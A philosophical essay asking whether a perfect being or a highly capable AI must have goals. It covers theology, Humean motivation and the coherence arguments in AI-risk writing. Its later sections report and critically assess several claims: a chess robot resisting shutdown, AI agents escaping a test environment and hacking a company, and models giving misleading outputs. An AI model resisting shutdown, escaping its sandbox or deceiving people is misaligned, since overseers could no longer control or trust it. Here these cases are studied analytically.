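Suppose a perfect being can either make a meadow full of contented rabbits or rest. An observer knows that the being is omniscient, needs nothing and never acts irrationally. The kinds of reasons the being has determine how much the observer can predict about its choice.

Suppose first that the rabbits' happiness is a requiring reason to make them and nothing counts against it. The observer can be certain that the being will make them, and that their happiness is at least part of why. If the rabbits would be miserable, and their misery is a requiring reason against making them, the being will certainly rest. It has a goal in the thin sense, because it ranks happy rabbits above no rabbits, and no rabbits above miserable ones. If it has equally strong requiring reasons to rest and to make happy rabbits, the observer can't tell which it will do, but either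 way it will act on the reasons for what it does.

Now suppose there are only justifying reasons, the rabbits' happiness on one side and the purity of an uncreated world on the other. Either choice would be rational, so the observer can't use the being's rationality to predict which it will make. Murphy thinks the observer can't even assign a probability, because such reasons, he says, don't dispose a perfect being towards one choice, "however mildly". He uses this to argue that the suffering we see is not evidence against a perfect being, because we had no grounds for expecting such a being to prevent it. Wilson points out that the same reasoning undermines some arguments for God. Swinburne, for instance, argues that God would be fairly likely to make free and morally aware creatures, and counts our existence as evidence that God exists. Murphy replies that losing an argument for God's existence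 doesn't show that his account of God is wrong.

Wilson thinks the observer can do better, because a being may be permitted to do something and still be unable to choose it. He distinguishes reasons that make an act good in some way from the mere absence of objections. He has no objection to waving his arms about alone in his office, for example, but nothing else counts in favour of it. The rabbits' happiness does make creating them good in some way, so a perfect being that recognizes this will have some motivation to create them. Murphy also holds that a perfect being has no brute preferences, meaning likings that don't come from its reasons. If so, nothing could lead it to follow the weaker reason. If the rabbits' happiness is a stronger reason than purity, the being will create the rabbits, even though resting would not be irrational.

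Wilson seems right that Murphy can't easily hold both that the being is completely unpredictable and that only reasons can move it. But Wilson's prediction requires the observer to know which reason is stronger, and happiness and purity may not be comparable. If the being has brute preferences, the observer would have to know those too, and couldn't discover them by working out what is rational. We can predict that a man will often wear a navy tie only if we know he likes navy blue or have seen how he dresses. And if Mawson is right about whims, then even if rabbits appeared, that wouldn't prove the being made them for the sake of their happiness.

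Finally, suppose there is no reason either to act or to rest. Leibniz would predict rest, since nothing would move the being to act. Wilson also doubts that a being with no motivation at all could make even an arbitrary choice. Mawson thinks it could make the rabbits on a whim. If he is right, the observer can't predict what it will do, and shouldn't even assume that the chances are equal. We give a coin even chances because we know about its shape and how people toss it, and we know nothing similar about a whim. Mawson mentions the view that resting needs no explanation because it is only a failure to act, but even if that is true, it doesn't make resting more likely.

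If the being makes the rabbits on a whim, it has acted without a goal even in the thin sense, because it did not choose according to any ranking. The observer would then have no reason to expect it to look after the rabbits.

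## The argument that a mind that cannot be moved is not an agent

Some critics deny that the unchanging God of Aquinas and Anselm has a mind at all. In *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the Scottish philosopher David Hume has three friends argue about God. Demea, the most orthodox of them, contrasts God's mind with ours. He says that our ideas, feelings and opinions constantly replace one another, and that when we reason, our thoughts don't keep the same order even for a moment. God, he says, sees past, present and future in one act, and his love, hatred, mercy and justice are a single operation.

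Cleanthes answers that a "wholly simple, and totally immutable" mind would have no thought, reason, will, love or hatred, and so would be "no mind at all". He thinks calling it a mind is a misuse of words, like describing a bounded space with no shape. He says people who believe in such a God are atheists without knowing it.

A bounded space obviously must have a shape, but it is less obvious that a mind must change. Some mental activities take time, such as working out a sum, being surprised or changing one's opinion, and an unchanging mind could do none of them. But knowing that seven is prime isn't a process, and a man who looks at a painting for a minute without shifting his attention sees it the whole time. Cleanthes admits that he knows only of minds that resemble ours, so all his evidence comes from creatures whose thoughts keep changing.

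Cleanthes has a better case against simplicity. To see that a boat in a painting is to the left of a pier, a viewer has to distinguish the boat from the pier. Likewise, a being that prefers one outcome to another has to distinguish between them. Aquinas would say that a single act of understanding can take in many things at once, but then the act seems to have some structure. A mind with many distinct thoughts that never changed would be easier to defend against Cleanthes than a mind with no distinctions in it.

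The third friend, the sceptic Philo, objects that if God's mind contains distinct ideas in a certain order, like an architect's plan of a house, we can ask what put them in that order, just as we can ask about the order of the world. Cleanthes replies that he can name the cause of something without knowing the cause of that cause. This is reasonable in ordinary life. But the more God's mind resembles ours, the harder it is to believe, as Demea did, that God needs no further explanation.

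### Being affected by others

Other critics object more to the idea that no one can affect God than to the idea that he never changes. These are separate complaints, since an unchanging being could still grieve.

The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne thought that a perfect being would be affected by everything. *The Passibility of God* (Chow, 2018) quotes his claim that "sympathetic dependence is a sign of excellence" and increases as we go up the scale of being. Hartshorne held that joy is the best response to someone's joy, and sorrow to someone's sorrow, so a perfect being's sympathy would vary with every joy and sorrow in the world.

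Nicholas Wolterstorff, whom Chow also discusses, argues that nobody can love without being open to sorrow. A worker can grade potatoes without caring what happens to the good ones. But to love someone is to value how they fare, and Wolterstorff can't imagine valuing something without feeling at least a little delight when it is there or a little unhappiness when it isn't.

Chow considers an objection she credits to Mark Murphy. Suppose one father has milder emotions than another but treats his children just as well. We wouldn't say that he loves them less. We can then imagine his emotions becoming milder until he has none, and it is hard to say at what point he stopped loving them. Chow replies that the mild father still feels more about his children than about his favourite television programme, whereas a father with no emotions would feel nothing about either the death of his child or the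 cancellation of the programme. This reply works only if feelings alone can show what matters to him. His choices could show it too, since he might give up the programme, his savings and his sleep for the child.

Scrutton (2024), in *Relational Agency and Spiritual Well-Being*, traces the disagreement to two ideals of agency. On the first, the best agent governs itself completely and nothing outside it can influence it, so emotion counts as a weakness because it lets other people hurt or please us. On the second, the best agent also responds emotionally to others, so emotion counts as an ability.

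Scrutton supports the second ideal with the case of David Hilfiker, a doctor with depression. He usually had the energy to do his work, but he almost always felt distant from his family. One Christmas his eight-year-old daughter gave him a present she had made. He said he liked it, but she could tell he was pretending. Scrutton concludes that Hilfiker lacked a kind of agency, because he couldn't respond to his family as he wished.

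The case shows that the ability to respond emotionally is valuable to people, but a perfect being may be different. Scrutton notes that a tail is good for a haddock, yet nobody infers from this that God has one. She answers that emotional response is a spiritual good, part of loving others well, and that we can expect God to resemble us more in spiritual goods than in bodily ones. Her opponents can say that only human love needs emotion. She replies that they may be projecting a human ideal, that of the invulnerable man who needs nobody. That may be true, but the same objection applies equally to her view. Hilfiker was also frustrated because he wanted to respond and couldn't, and a being without that wish would not be frustrated in this way.

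Scrutton's own solution is that God is both responsive and impassible by analogy, and also goes beyond both descriptions. She compares the two descriptions to strands of a rope. This can keep believers from taking either description too literally, but it doesn't settle whether a perfect being would act differently if a child fell ill.

Richard Creel's distinctions between nature, will, knowledge and feeling are more useful here. A being's will can stay fixed while its knowledge depends on others, as with Anselm's God. A doctor might decide, before any test results arrive, what she will do for each possible result. Her patients would then get different treatments according to their illnesses, but no result would change her plan, whatever she felt about it. Such a being would govern itself and still be responsive in its actions, so self-government and responsiveness conflict less than they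 seem to.

They still conflict over feeling. According to Chow, Creel argues that a God who suffered with everyone would be the "highest object of pity". People would want to pray for him, but there would be nobody to pray to. They could also deliberately make him suffer. If we say instead that he suffers only a little, or that his happiness overwhelms the suffering, we seem to imply that he doesn't love us very much.

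That last step is doubtful. The Buddha stayed calm when his pupils didn't listen, and it would be odd to conclude that he cared little about them.

Chow accepts that love in the fullest sense brings a risk of suffering, but she also thinks suffering is bad in itself and openness to it is an imperfection. If she is right on both points, no being could have every perfection. A defender of Hartshorne might compare sorrow over an evil to knowledge of it, since knowing everything includes knowing about evils. Chow answers that suffering is itself an evil, whereas knowledge of an evil isn't. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski counts the capacity for complete empathy as a perfection, and Mullins (2018), in *Why Can't the Impassible God Suffer?*, argues that a self-sufficient being could have it, because the capacity belongs to the being's nature and doesn't come from anyone else. The being's feelings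 would then depend on others, though its nature would not.

### What moves an agent

A perfect being that felt nothing could still be an agent, unless acting requires feelings or something like them. Hume thought it did. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, the total would give him no motive to act. Likewise, if we are indifferent to both a cause and its effect, knowing that one produces the other doesn't motivate us. In Hume's view, reason can direct an impulse, but the impulse has to come from a passion.

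Besides cravings, Hume's passions include calm ones such as kindness to children, love of life and a general liking for what is good. These cause so little disturbance that people notice them mainly by their effects, and often mistake them for reason. Aquinas distinguished will from passion, so he could deny that God has passions and still credit him with love. Hume would probably have called that love a calm passion.

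Hume's followers usually speak of desires, which they distinguish from beliefs by "direction of fit". Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote an illustration from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If eggs appear on both the list and the detective's record but the man bought none, the man's mistake is in his shopping and the detective's is in the record. A desire is like the list and a belief is like the record.

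Michael Smith distinguished beliefs from desires by how they respond to perception. A person's belief that it is sunny tends to disappear when they have a perception that it is not, while a desire for sunshine tends to survive that perception and disposes them to make it sunny, if they can. Smith used this contrast to argue that motivation requires desire. Having a motive means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, so that state must be a desire.

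Sobel and Copp think the contrast fails. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road but still believes that the road is dry. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win when they start losing. Smith could reply that the driver's belief would disappear if the driver believed what he seemed to see, but this uses the notion of belief to explain what belief is. These objections make it hard to define desire in Smith's way, but they don't show that anyone acts without a desire.

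The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a belief can move someone to act without an earlier desire. Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* describes the argument and its influence on other philosophers, among them Philippa Foot. In Foot's example, a man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Nagel would agree that the man wants to avoid being hungry, since we say this of anyone who acts for that purpose, whatever moved him. But in Nagel's view, we can say the man has this desire simply because his belief about tomorrow moved him, and the desire needn't be a further cause. Nagel doesn't deny that some desires, such as thirst, come before any reasoning.

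Pigden replies that the desire may still have helped cause the action, and he seems right. If a man is sunburnt, it follows that the sun has shone on him, but the sun still caused the burn. In the same way, it may follow from the man's shopping trip that he wanted to avoid hunger, and that desire may also have helped cause the trip. Nagel has shown how a belief might move someone by itself, but not that any belief does.

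Pigden illustrates the dispute with a rational mantis from Mars that likes eating human brains. She knows it would be wrong to eat Pigden's. On the Humean view, this knowledge won't stop her unless she also cares about him or about doing right. On Nagel's view, the knowledge could be enough to stop her, and if it leaves her unmoved, she isn't fully rational. Pigden thinks Nagel can call her less than fully rational only by building morality into the definition of "rational".

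A being that knew everything and desired nothing, even calmly, would know which children are ill and which drugs would cure them. On the Humean view, it would do nothing to help them, even though it was not cruel, because knowledge alone could not motivate it. In a later work, Hume wrote that facts which excite neither desire nor aversion can't be a motive "whether known or unknown".

On Nagel's view, the being might help them. If it knows that a child's pain is a reason to cure her, that judgement could move it by itself, and we could then truly say that it wanted her to recover. Swinburne's perfect being, which has no non-rational desires and does what it judges best, acts in roughly this way. This requires that there be such a reason, which Murphy doubts in the case of a perfect being, and that the being's judgements tend to affect what it does. A Humean will say that this tendency is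 a desire to do what there is reason to do. The two sides would then agree about how the being behaves, but disagree about whether a being that knew all the same reasons and lacked the tendency could be perfectly rational.

Neither view supports the claim that an agent has to be open to outside influence. "Cannot be moved" can mean that nothing outside a being can affect it, or that the being never has a motive. Hume's argument is about motives, and a motive needn't come from outside. A being could always have wanted children to be well, without anyone having caused that desire. Its will, at least, would be impassible, but Hume's theory would still allow it to act.

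### Minds that cannot act and minds that cannot enjoy

Besides asking whether an agent needs a motive, we can ask whether a mind needs to be able to act at all. In *Mental Reality* (2009), Galen Strawson argues that philosophers have given behaviour too large a place in their accounts of the mind. He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the weather. They see, think, hope, feel and have desires, but they have no tendency to act. One of them may long for the rain to stop and be delighted when it does.

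If such beings are possible, a mind doesn't need to be able to act on the world, and a desire doesn't have to be a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson shows the second point. He is less persuaded by Strawson's own account, which ties wanting to pleasure and displeasure, because he thinks Strawson hardly argues for it.

A defender of the dispositional account can say that the Watcher would stop the rain if it were able to, and that this is enough of a disposition. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if we allow conditions this broad, everyone with a desire will automatically have a disposition. To make the Watcher able to stop the rain, we would have to give it limbs, nerves to control them, and some tendency to use them when it wants something, and we would then be describing a different creature.

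Milligan also notes that Strawson uses "action" to mean overt, public behaviour. This leaves open whether a Watcher can control its own thoughts. If it can decide to stop brooding about yesterday's hail and do a sum instead, it makes a choice and has a goal in the thin sense, though only about its own mind. To get a being with desires but no goals, we have to remove this ability too, so that the Watcher still has thoughts and feelings but no control over them.

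In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after Mr Spock's species in *Star Trek*, though his are more extreme. They are conscious and can see, hear and think, but they never have pleasure, pain, happiness or any other good or bad feeling. They still have aims, such as making discoveries or helping others, and they act on them. Siderits's zombie Buddha might also help people, but he would have no experiences at all, whereas a Vulcan lacks only the pleasant and unpleasant ones.

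Suppose a Vulcan is developing a vaccine and isn't disappointed when the first trial fails. She checks the data, changes the dose and starts again, and she turns down easier work to carry on. Wolterstorff would probably say that she only evaluates the vaccine, as the worker in the shed evaluates potatoes. But the worker doesn't mind what happens to the potatoes after he sorts them, and would sort turnips just as readily. The Vulcan acts to get one outcome and avoid another, so she has a goal in the thin sense. She also has a functional desire, because the vaccine doesn't exist yet and she is in a state that makes her work towards it.

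Whether the Vulcan has desires depends on the theory of desire. If desires are dispositions to act, the Vulcan has them and the Watchers don't, but the reverse is true if every desire involves pleasure or displeasure. Hume can be read either way. He writes that our likes and aversions arise from the prospect of pleasure or pain, which would leave a Vulcan with no motives. But he also thinks that some passions, such as resentment, move us independently of any pleasure we expect, and that we notice calm passions mainly through what we do. If a calm passion can be entirely unfelt, the Vulcan may have one.

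The two cases also show that Scrutton's two ideals can occur separately. A Vulcan can govern herself and get things done but can't respond emotionally to anyone, while a Watcher could grieve for a neighbour caught in a hailstorm but couldn't do anything to shelter him.

It isn't easy to see a contradiction in the description of either being, though someone might doubt that either is possible. Perhaps no creature could develop hopes about the weather without ever having acted, and perhaps no brain could set priorities without feelings. These would be good objections if the claim were that such beings are likely to exist. But Cleanthes said that an unchanging mind was a contradiction, and anyone who says the same of a mind that can't act, or of an agent without feelings, has to find the contradiction in these descriptions.

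### What the word "agent" includes

Having a mind, having a motive and being an agent are therefore different things. The Watcher who can't even direct its thoughts has a mind and desires, but its desires never move it to do anything, so it isn't an agent. The Vulcan has a mind and acts on its motives. On the Humean view, an all-knowing being with no desires would still have a mind but no motives.

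Whether an agent could lack a goal depends partly on what "agent" means. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) uses the word for any being whose behaviour is so complex that explaining it requires appeal to what the being desires for its own sake and what it believes about how to get it. His agents include babies, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects. On this definition every agent has a goal, and a being without one wouldn't be a counterexample because it wouldn't count as an agent.

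Smith tries to derive more than this from the definition. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, and he thinks we can also rank agents by how well they do what agents do. The best agents would reliably do what they had most reason to do, even if circumstances changed. An agent can't do this if its own later self or other agents get in its way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want all agents to keep their abilities to learn and to get what they want, and would not want to interfere with anyone.

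This conclusion depends on both the definition and Smith's assumption that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who leave each other alone. An agent could also avoid interference by being stronger than everyone else. Smith says such success is fragile, because the agent might have been weaker or had stronger neighbours. But someone who cares only about results could accept that risk and still be an agent by Smith's definition. So even if every agent must have a goal, it doesn't follow that the goal is kind.

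We could also use "agent" more loosely, for anything that chooses what it does. Mawson's God, who makes the rabbits on a whim, would then be an agent without a goal. Smith could reply that this God must have wanted to make them, since he made them on purpose. But if our only evidence for this desire is that he made the rabbits, it may be just the kind of desire that Nagel thought we ascribe to anyone who acts.

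Whether a maximally capable agent must have goals therefore depends on the definition of "agent". On Smith's definition it must, but we can't apply that conclusion to the machine that the engineers switched on until we know whether the machine is an agent. On the looser definition, the claim that it must have goals could be false, so it needs an argument.

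## The argument that advanced AI becomes goal-directed

In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Stephen Omohundro begins his case about advanced AI by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition is close to Smith's. The goal could be anything, and the system could be a neural network or a theorem prover. His example is a robot that plays chess.

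Every system he discusses therefore has a goal from the start. He tries to show that as such a system improves itself, its choices will come to serve one consistent ranking of outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, reasons similarly in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Their argument, usually called the coherence argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences break certain axioms can be exploited, meaning that it will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
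2. A sufficiently capable agent will not let itself be exploited.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
5. So a sufficiently capable agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.

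### The axioms and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a version of line 4 in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns preferences between gambles with known probabilities, and it uses four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
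- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as getting B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same gamble with B in place of A.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem isn't about exploitation, so defenders of line 1 need a separate argument for it, and they usually offer a money pump.

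Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. The agent then has A again and is 3 poorer. Omohundro points out that such an agent loses out even without a trader. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it will waste its time driving in circles.

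An agent that looks ahead may escape this pump. Suppose the trading stops as soon as it refuses an offer. When it has C, it can see that accepting B would lead it back to A, which it likes less than C. So it pays once, then refuses B. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that exploit agents that look ahead, but an agent is less likely to meet one of those by accident.

Yudkowsky also argues from the example of a hospital, with no trader involved. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would save one child for $1 million, while spending $10,000 on teaching nurses better hygiene would save an expected hundred people. If Robert pays $900,000 per life for one programme and turns down another that costs $400,000 per life, he could usually save more people by moving the money. So even if he would be horrified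 to put a price on a life, he must act as if he had a consistent one to avoid losing lives he could have saved.

Yudkowsky grants that logic doesn't require Robert to want to save lives, or to value a child's life and a grandparent's equally. But if Robert pays inconsistent prices for whatever he wants to save, he will save less of it than he could have.

### An agent with nothing to lose

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has a flat ranking, and we can give every outcome a utility of zero. This ranking is complete and consistent, so it satisfies the first two axioms. It can't break continuity or independence either, because those axioms, as stated above, apply only when an agent prefers one thing to another.

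The money pump doesn't work on this agent. It has no reason to pay 1 for a swap, so it can refuse every offer. It could also accept every offer until it had nothing left and be no worse off by its own standards, since it doesn't care about money either. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange, makes three trades, and ends with five apples and one orange. He says that if apples have any positive value to her, she has done worse than she could have. An agent that placed no value on apples would lose nothing it cared about by making the same trades.

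In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler points out that the axioms require so little that they are compatible with an agent that never acts, an agent that values all outcomes equally, and any agent that acts only once, since inconsistency takes at least two choices. An agent with no preferences, not even indifference, would break the completeness axiom, but nobody could exploit it. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their preferences.

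Coherence therefore limits how an agent can combine its wants, but it doesn't give the agent any. The machine that the engineers switched on could satisfy every axiom while ranking all outcomes equally, which doesn't count as having a goal. Omohundro could reply that he didn't mean such a machine, and his definition does exclude it. But then the agent has a goal by definition, and the argument shows only that its goals will become more consistent.

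### Whether every behaviour serves a ranking

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that line 5 is nearly empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if we give a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Yet nobody would say that the robot was trying to achieve anything. Dennett's lectern maximises expected utility in the same way by staying where it is.

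The money pump argument has a similar problem. Someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home ends up where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. An agent that pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A might also enjoy swapping. We can say it has wasted its money only if we already know that it cares about what it ends up with and not about how it got there.

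In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound, but suggests that behaviour is goal-directed when the shortest way to predict it is to model it as maximising utility. "It is trying to win" is a much shorter description of a chess program than a list of its replies to every position. The utility function for the twitching robot has to include a complete description of the twitching, so it is no shorter than that description. This seems to be the right way to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour, and it is close to Dennett's reason for not attributing desires to the lectern. But it doesn't give us a reason to expect that capable agents will be goal-directed.

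Another reply limits what can count as an outcome. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent that moves through a series of states, where each action fully determines the next state. They assign values only to the state at some final time, so a liking for twitching or swapping along the way does not count. Some behaviour then fits no strict ranking, such as ending up in a red room when the agent could have reached a blue one, and on another occasion ending up in the blue room when it could have reached the red one.

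This answers Shah's examples, but it doesn't deal with indifference. If the agent considers all final states equally good, it can go to either room on any occasion without being inconsistent. To rule this out, we have to assume that the agent prefers some final states to others, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to line 1. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that an agent can break the axioms without ever choosing a strategy that leaves it worse off than another would have. His main case concerns completeness. Suppose a woman owns a violin and its bow. She prefers the violin with the bow to the violin alone, but has no preference between either of these and a telescope. She isn't indifferent either, because then adding the bow would make her prefer the violin to the telescope. She might trade the violin and bow for the telescope,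 then the telescope for the violin alone, and so lose the bow for nothing. But she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She then keeps the telescope, and her preferences remain incomplete.

A defender can reply that once she has the telescope, she acts as if she preferred it to the violin alone, so the rule gradually makes her look like someone with complete preferences. That may be true, but she was never at risk of losing the bow, so the threat of exploitation gave her no reason to complete her preferences in advance. Thornley's objection is serious for anyone who thinks that advanced AI must maximise expected utility. It matters less to the question of whether such an AI must have a goal, because the woman still ranks a violin with a bow above a violin without one, and that gives her a goal.

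### Whether agents become more consistent

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks Shah's critics can still defend a weaker version of the coherence argument. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence puts pressure on agents even if it doesn't logically guarantee goals. The twitching robot is under no such pressure. But an agent that already has some conflicting preferences loses by them, and if it notices this and can change itself, it has a reason to become more consistent. Omohundro makes a similar point about self-improvement. He says that competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting, but an AI that inspects its own design can look for all its possible weaknesses.

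Whether an AI would remove its exploitable preferences depends on how much effort that would take. Adam Bales (2023) sets out the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* and concludes that it fails. One difficulty is that an agent can be exploitable without ever losing anything. A man who would pay to trade three obscure stamps in a circle loses nothing if nobody ever offers him the stamps, and finding every such circle in his preferences might take him years.

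The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no physical computer, however capable, could work out a complete utility function for realistic situations, because the number of possible combinations of relevant factors grows too fast. Even someone buying a household product might care about its price, safety, looks, reliability and bulk, and about how each affects the others. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But he suggests that if a powerful machine still makes circular choices because the calculation is too hard, people won't be able to detect them either, so it may make sense for them to treat the machine as coherent. This is plausible for problems on which the machine is far ahead of us, though a system can be excellent at some things and obviously confused about others.

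In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that the pressure always leads to consistency. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value it gives oranges to match pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples, and it values oranges and pears equally, so its preferences still form a circle. She guesses that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

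Grace also describes systems, which she calls weak pseudo-agents, that have no tendency to make themselves more consistent. A household robot could keep a house tidy reliably by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It wouldn't look for new ways of tidying, and it would never become more consistent unless one of the rules made it examine its own design. At the other extreme, she imagines a thermostat that pursues a room temperature of 68 degrees so strongly that it renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire. Even that thermostat would fall short of perfect utility maximisation, which she thinks is impossible to compute, so the question is how far along this range advanced AI will be.

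### Selection for finishing tasks

Besides coherence, Grace lists two reasons to expect goal-directed AI. First, such systems are useful because they can work out how to achieve an objective, which a person would otherwise have to do. A goalless machine may be possible, but few companies would pay for one. Second, training may produce systems with goals even if nobody intends it to. Unlike the coherence argument, these reasons could explain how an agent gets a goal in the first place.

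Nate Soares, who has written a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, develops the point about training in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. When he wrote it, AI systems were bad at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares thinks these facts are closely connected. Suppose a system is managing the construction of a bridge and the steel supplier goes bankrupt. Reciting the usual steps will not get the bridge built, so the system has to find another supplier or redesign the bridge to use less steel. Soares counts behaviour like this as a kind of wanting, whether or not the system feels anything, so it amounts to having a goal in the thin sense.

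If Soares is right, selecting systems for finishing long tasks also selects for goals, even if no one looks for goals directly. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page on the companion website to his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with human evolution. Prehistoric people who kept pursuing a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than people who sat idle all day, and they passed their drives on to their descendants.

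Someone objected to Soares that a person could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* includes a reply that this changes the subject, because the question was whether anyone can make such a plan without wanting anything at all. Someone who writes a plan usually wants to write a good one. This seems right, but it supports only a modest conclusion, since the planner's goal might be only to finish the plan, and a system might have such a goal for an afternoon and then lose it.

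Buyers also don't always want a more determined system. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If systems that maximise utility tend to do things their owners hate, buyers have a reason to prefer weaker pseudo-agents. She thinks buyers will probably still choose more determined systems than would be best for everyone, because other people will bear some of the harm.

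### Capability without wants

Drexler accepts that AI can pursue goals, but thinks people expect intelligence to come with goals because every intelligent thing they knew had evolved. His 2019 report describes advanced AI as a collection of services. A translation system, for example, takes a text in one language and returns it in another. It might translate far better than any human and still have no interest in what happened to the text afterwards. A human interpreter who sees that her listener is confused will rephrase the sentence because she wants him to understand, while the translation system does nothing unless someone gives it another sentence.

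In his essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler gives a reason to think that training favours systems of this kind. Natural selection works on whole organisms, which leave descendants only if they live long enough to reproduce. Training adjusts a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at its tasks, and doesn't usually reward the system for continuing to exist. Drexler compares AI to domestic animals such as cattle, which breeders selected for milk and docility and which would do badly in the wild.

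He accepts that AI systems can imitate people with goals, having learned from enormous amounts of their writing, and that some forms of training or design can produce lasting goals, but he claims that capability by itself doesn't. He also says that his opponents have the harder case to make, since they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, whereas he only has to describe some that don't. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the result is inevitable. It doesn't refute someone who thinks it is usual, because a few translation systems could stay harmless even if most highly capable AIs became dangerous agents.

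The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature has a sense of self, a strong impulse to survive, and a bundle of drives that it carries from one situation to another. A digital system has only narrow, context-dependent targets that its makers or users have specified. He quotes Drexler's point that selection in AI doesn't work on whole systems trying to survive.

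Boudry doesn't deny that machines could evolve such drives. Dan Hendrycks had argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them instincts for survival and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that it matters who does the selecting, because selection directed by people is less Darwinian than competition in the wild. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry adds that natural selection works as well in silicon as in carbon. He finds it odd that people who worry about AI say more about the reasons a clever machine might have to survive than about evolution. He supports banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves.

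Boudry's distinction is useful, but both of his kinds of goal are goals in the thin sense. A system that spends a week trying to get software working, and changes its approach whenever a test fails, ranks working software above broken software, regardless of who gave it the task. One reader replied to Boudry that AI agents had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, which took only competence, not malice. Boudry can accept this and still say that the agents had no wants of their own, though that might not reassure the people whose systems were hacked.

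His argument about deception is less convincing. He says that a moth whose wings mislead birds really deceives them, because the survival of its genes is at stake, whereas a language model only appears to deceive, because nothing about its future depends on whether it succeeds. But a moth that has laid her last eggs has no more offspring to gain, and her wings still mislead birds because of past selection. A model's training is also past selection, and it favoured outputs that scored well. If a model produces a misleading output because similar outputs scored well in training, the explanation has the same form as the one for the moth, even though the model has never had to survive.

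### Where a new desire could come from

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg defend a more general limit on how machines get goals. They argue that an agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, but it has to derive a new desire from one it already has or get it through some outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A man who wants to visit his sister can come to want a train ticket by thinking about how to get there, but if he had no desires, learning the train times wouldn't make him want a ticket.

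They apply this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games better than any human. They say an agent needs "productive desires", which can direct its behaviour in more than one context, to act across many different situations. AlphaZero's desires, if it has any, concern only the game in front of it. It can derive a desire to protect its queen from a desire to win, but not an interest in anything away from the board. So AlphaZero wouldn't suddenly become a general agent by improving itself, however good it got at chess.

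Omohundro, by contrast, expects his chess robot to resist being switched off, because it can't play any more chess if it is off. The disagreement is partly about what the robots want. A robot that wants there to be as many chess victories as possible has a reason to care about its power supply, but one that only selects the best move in whatever position it is shown has no such reason, and getting better at selecting moves doesn't give it one.

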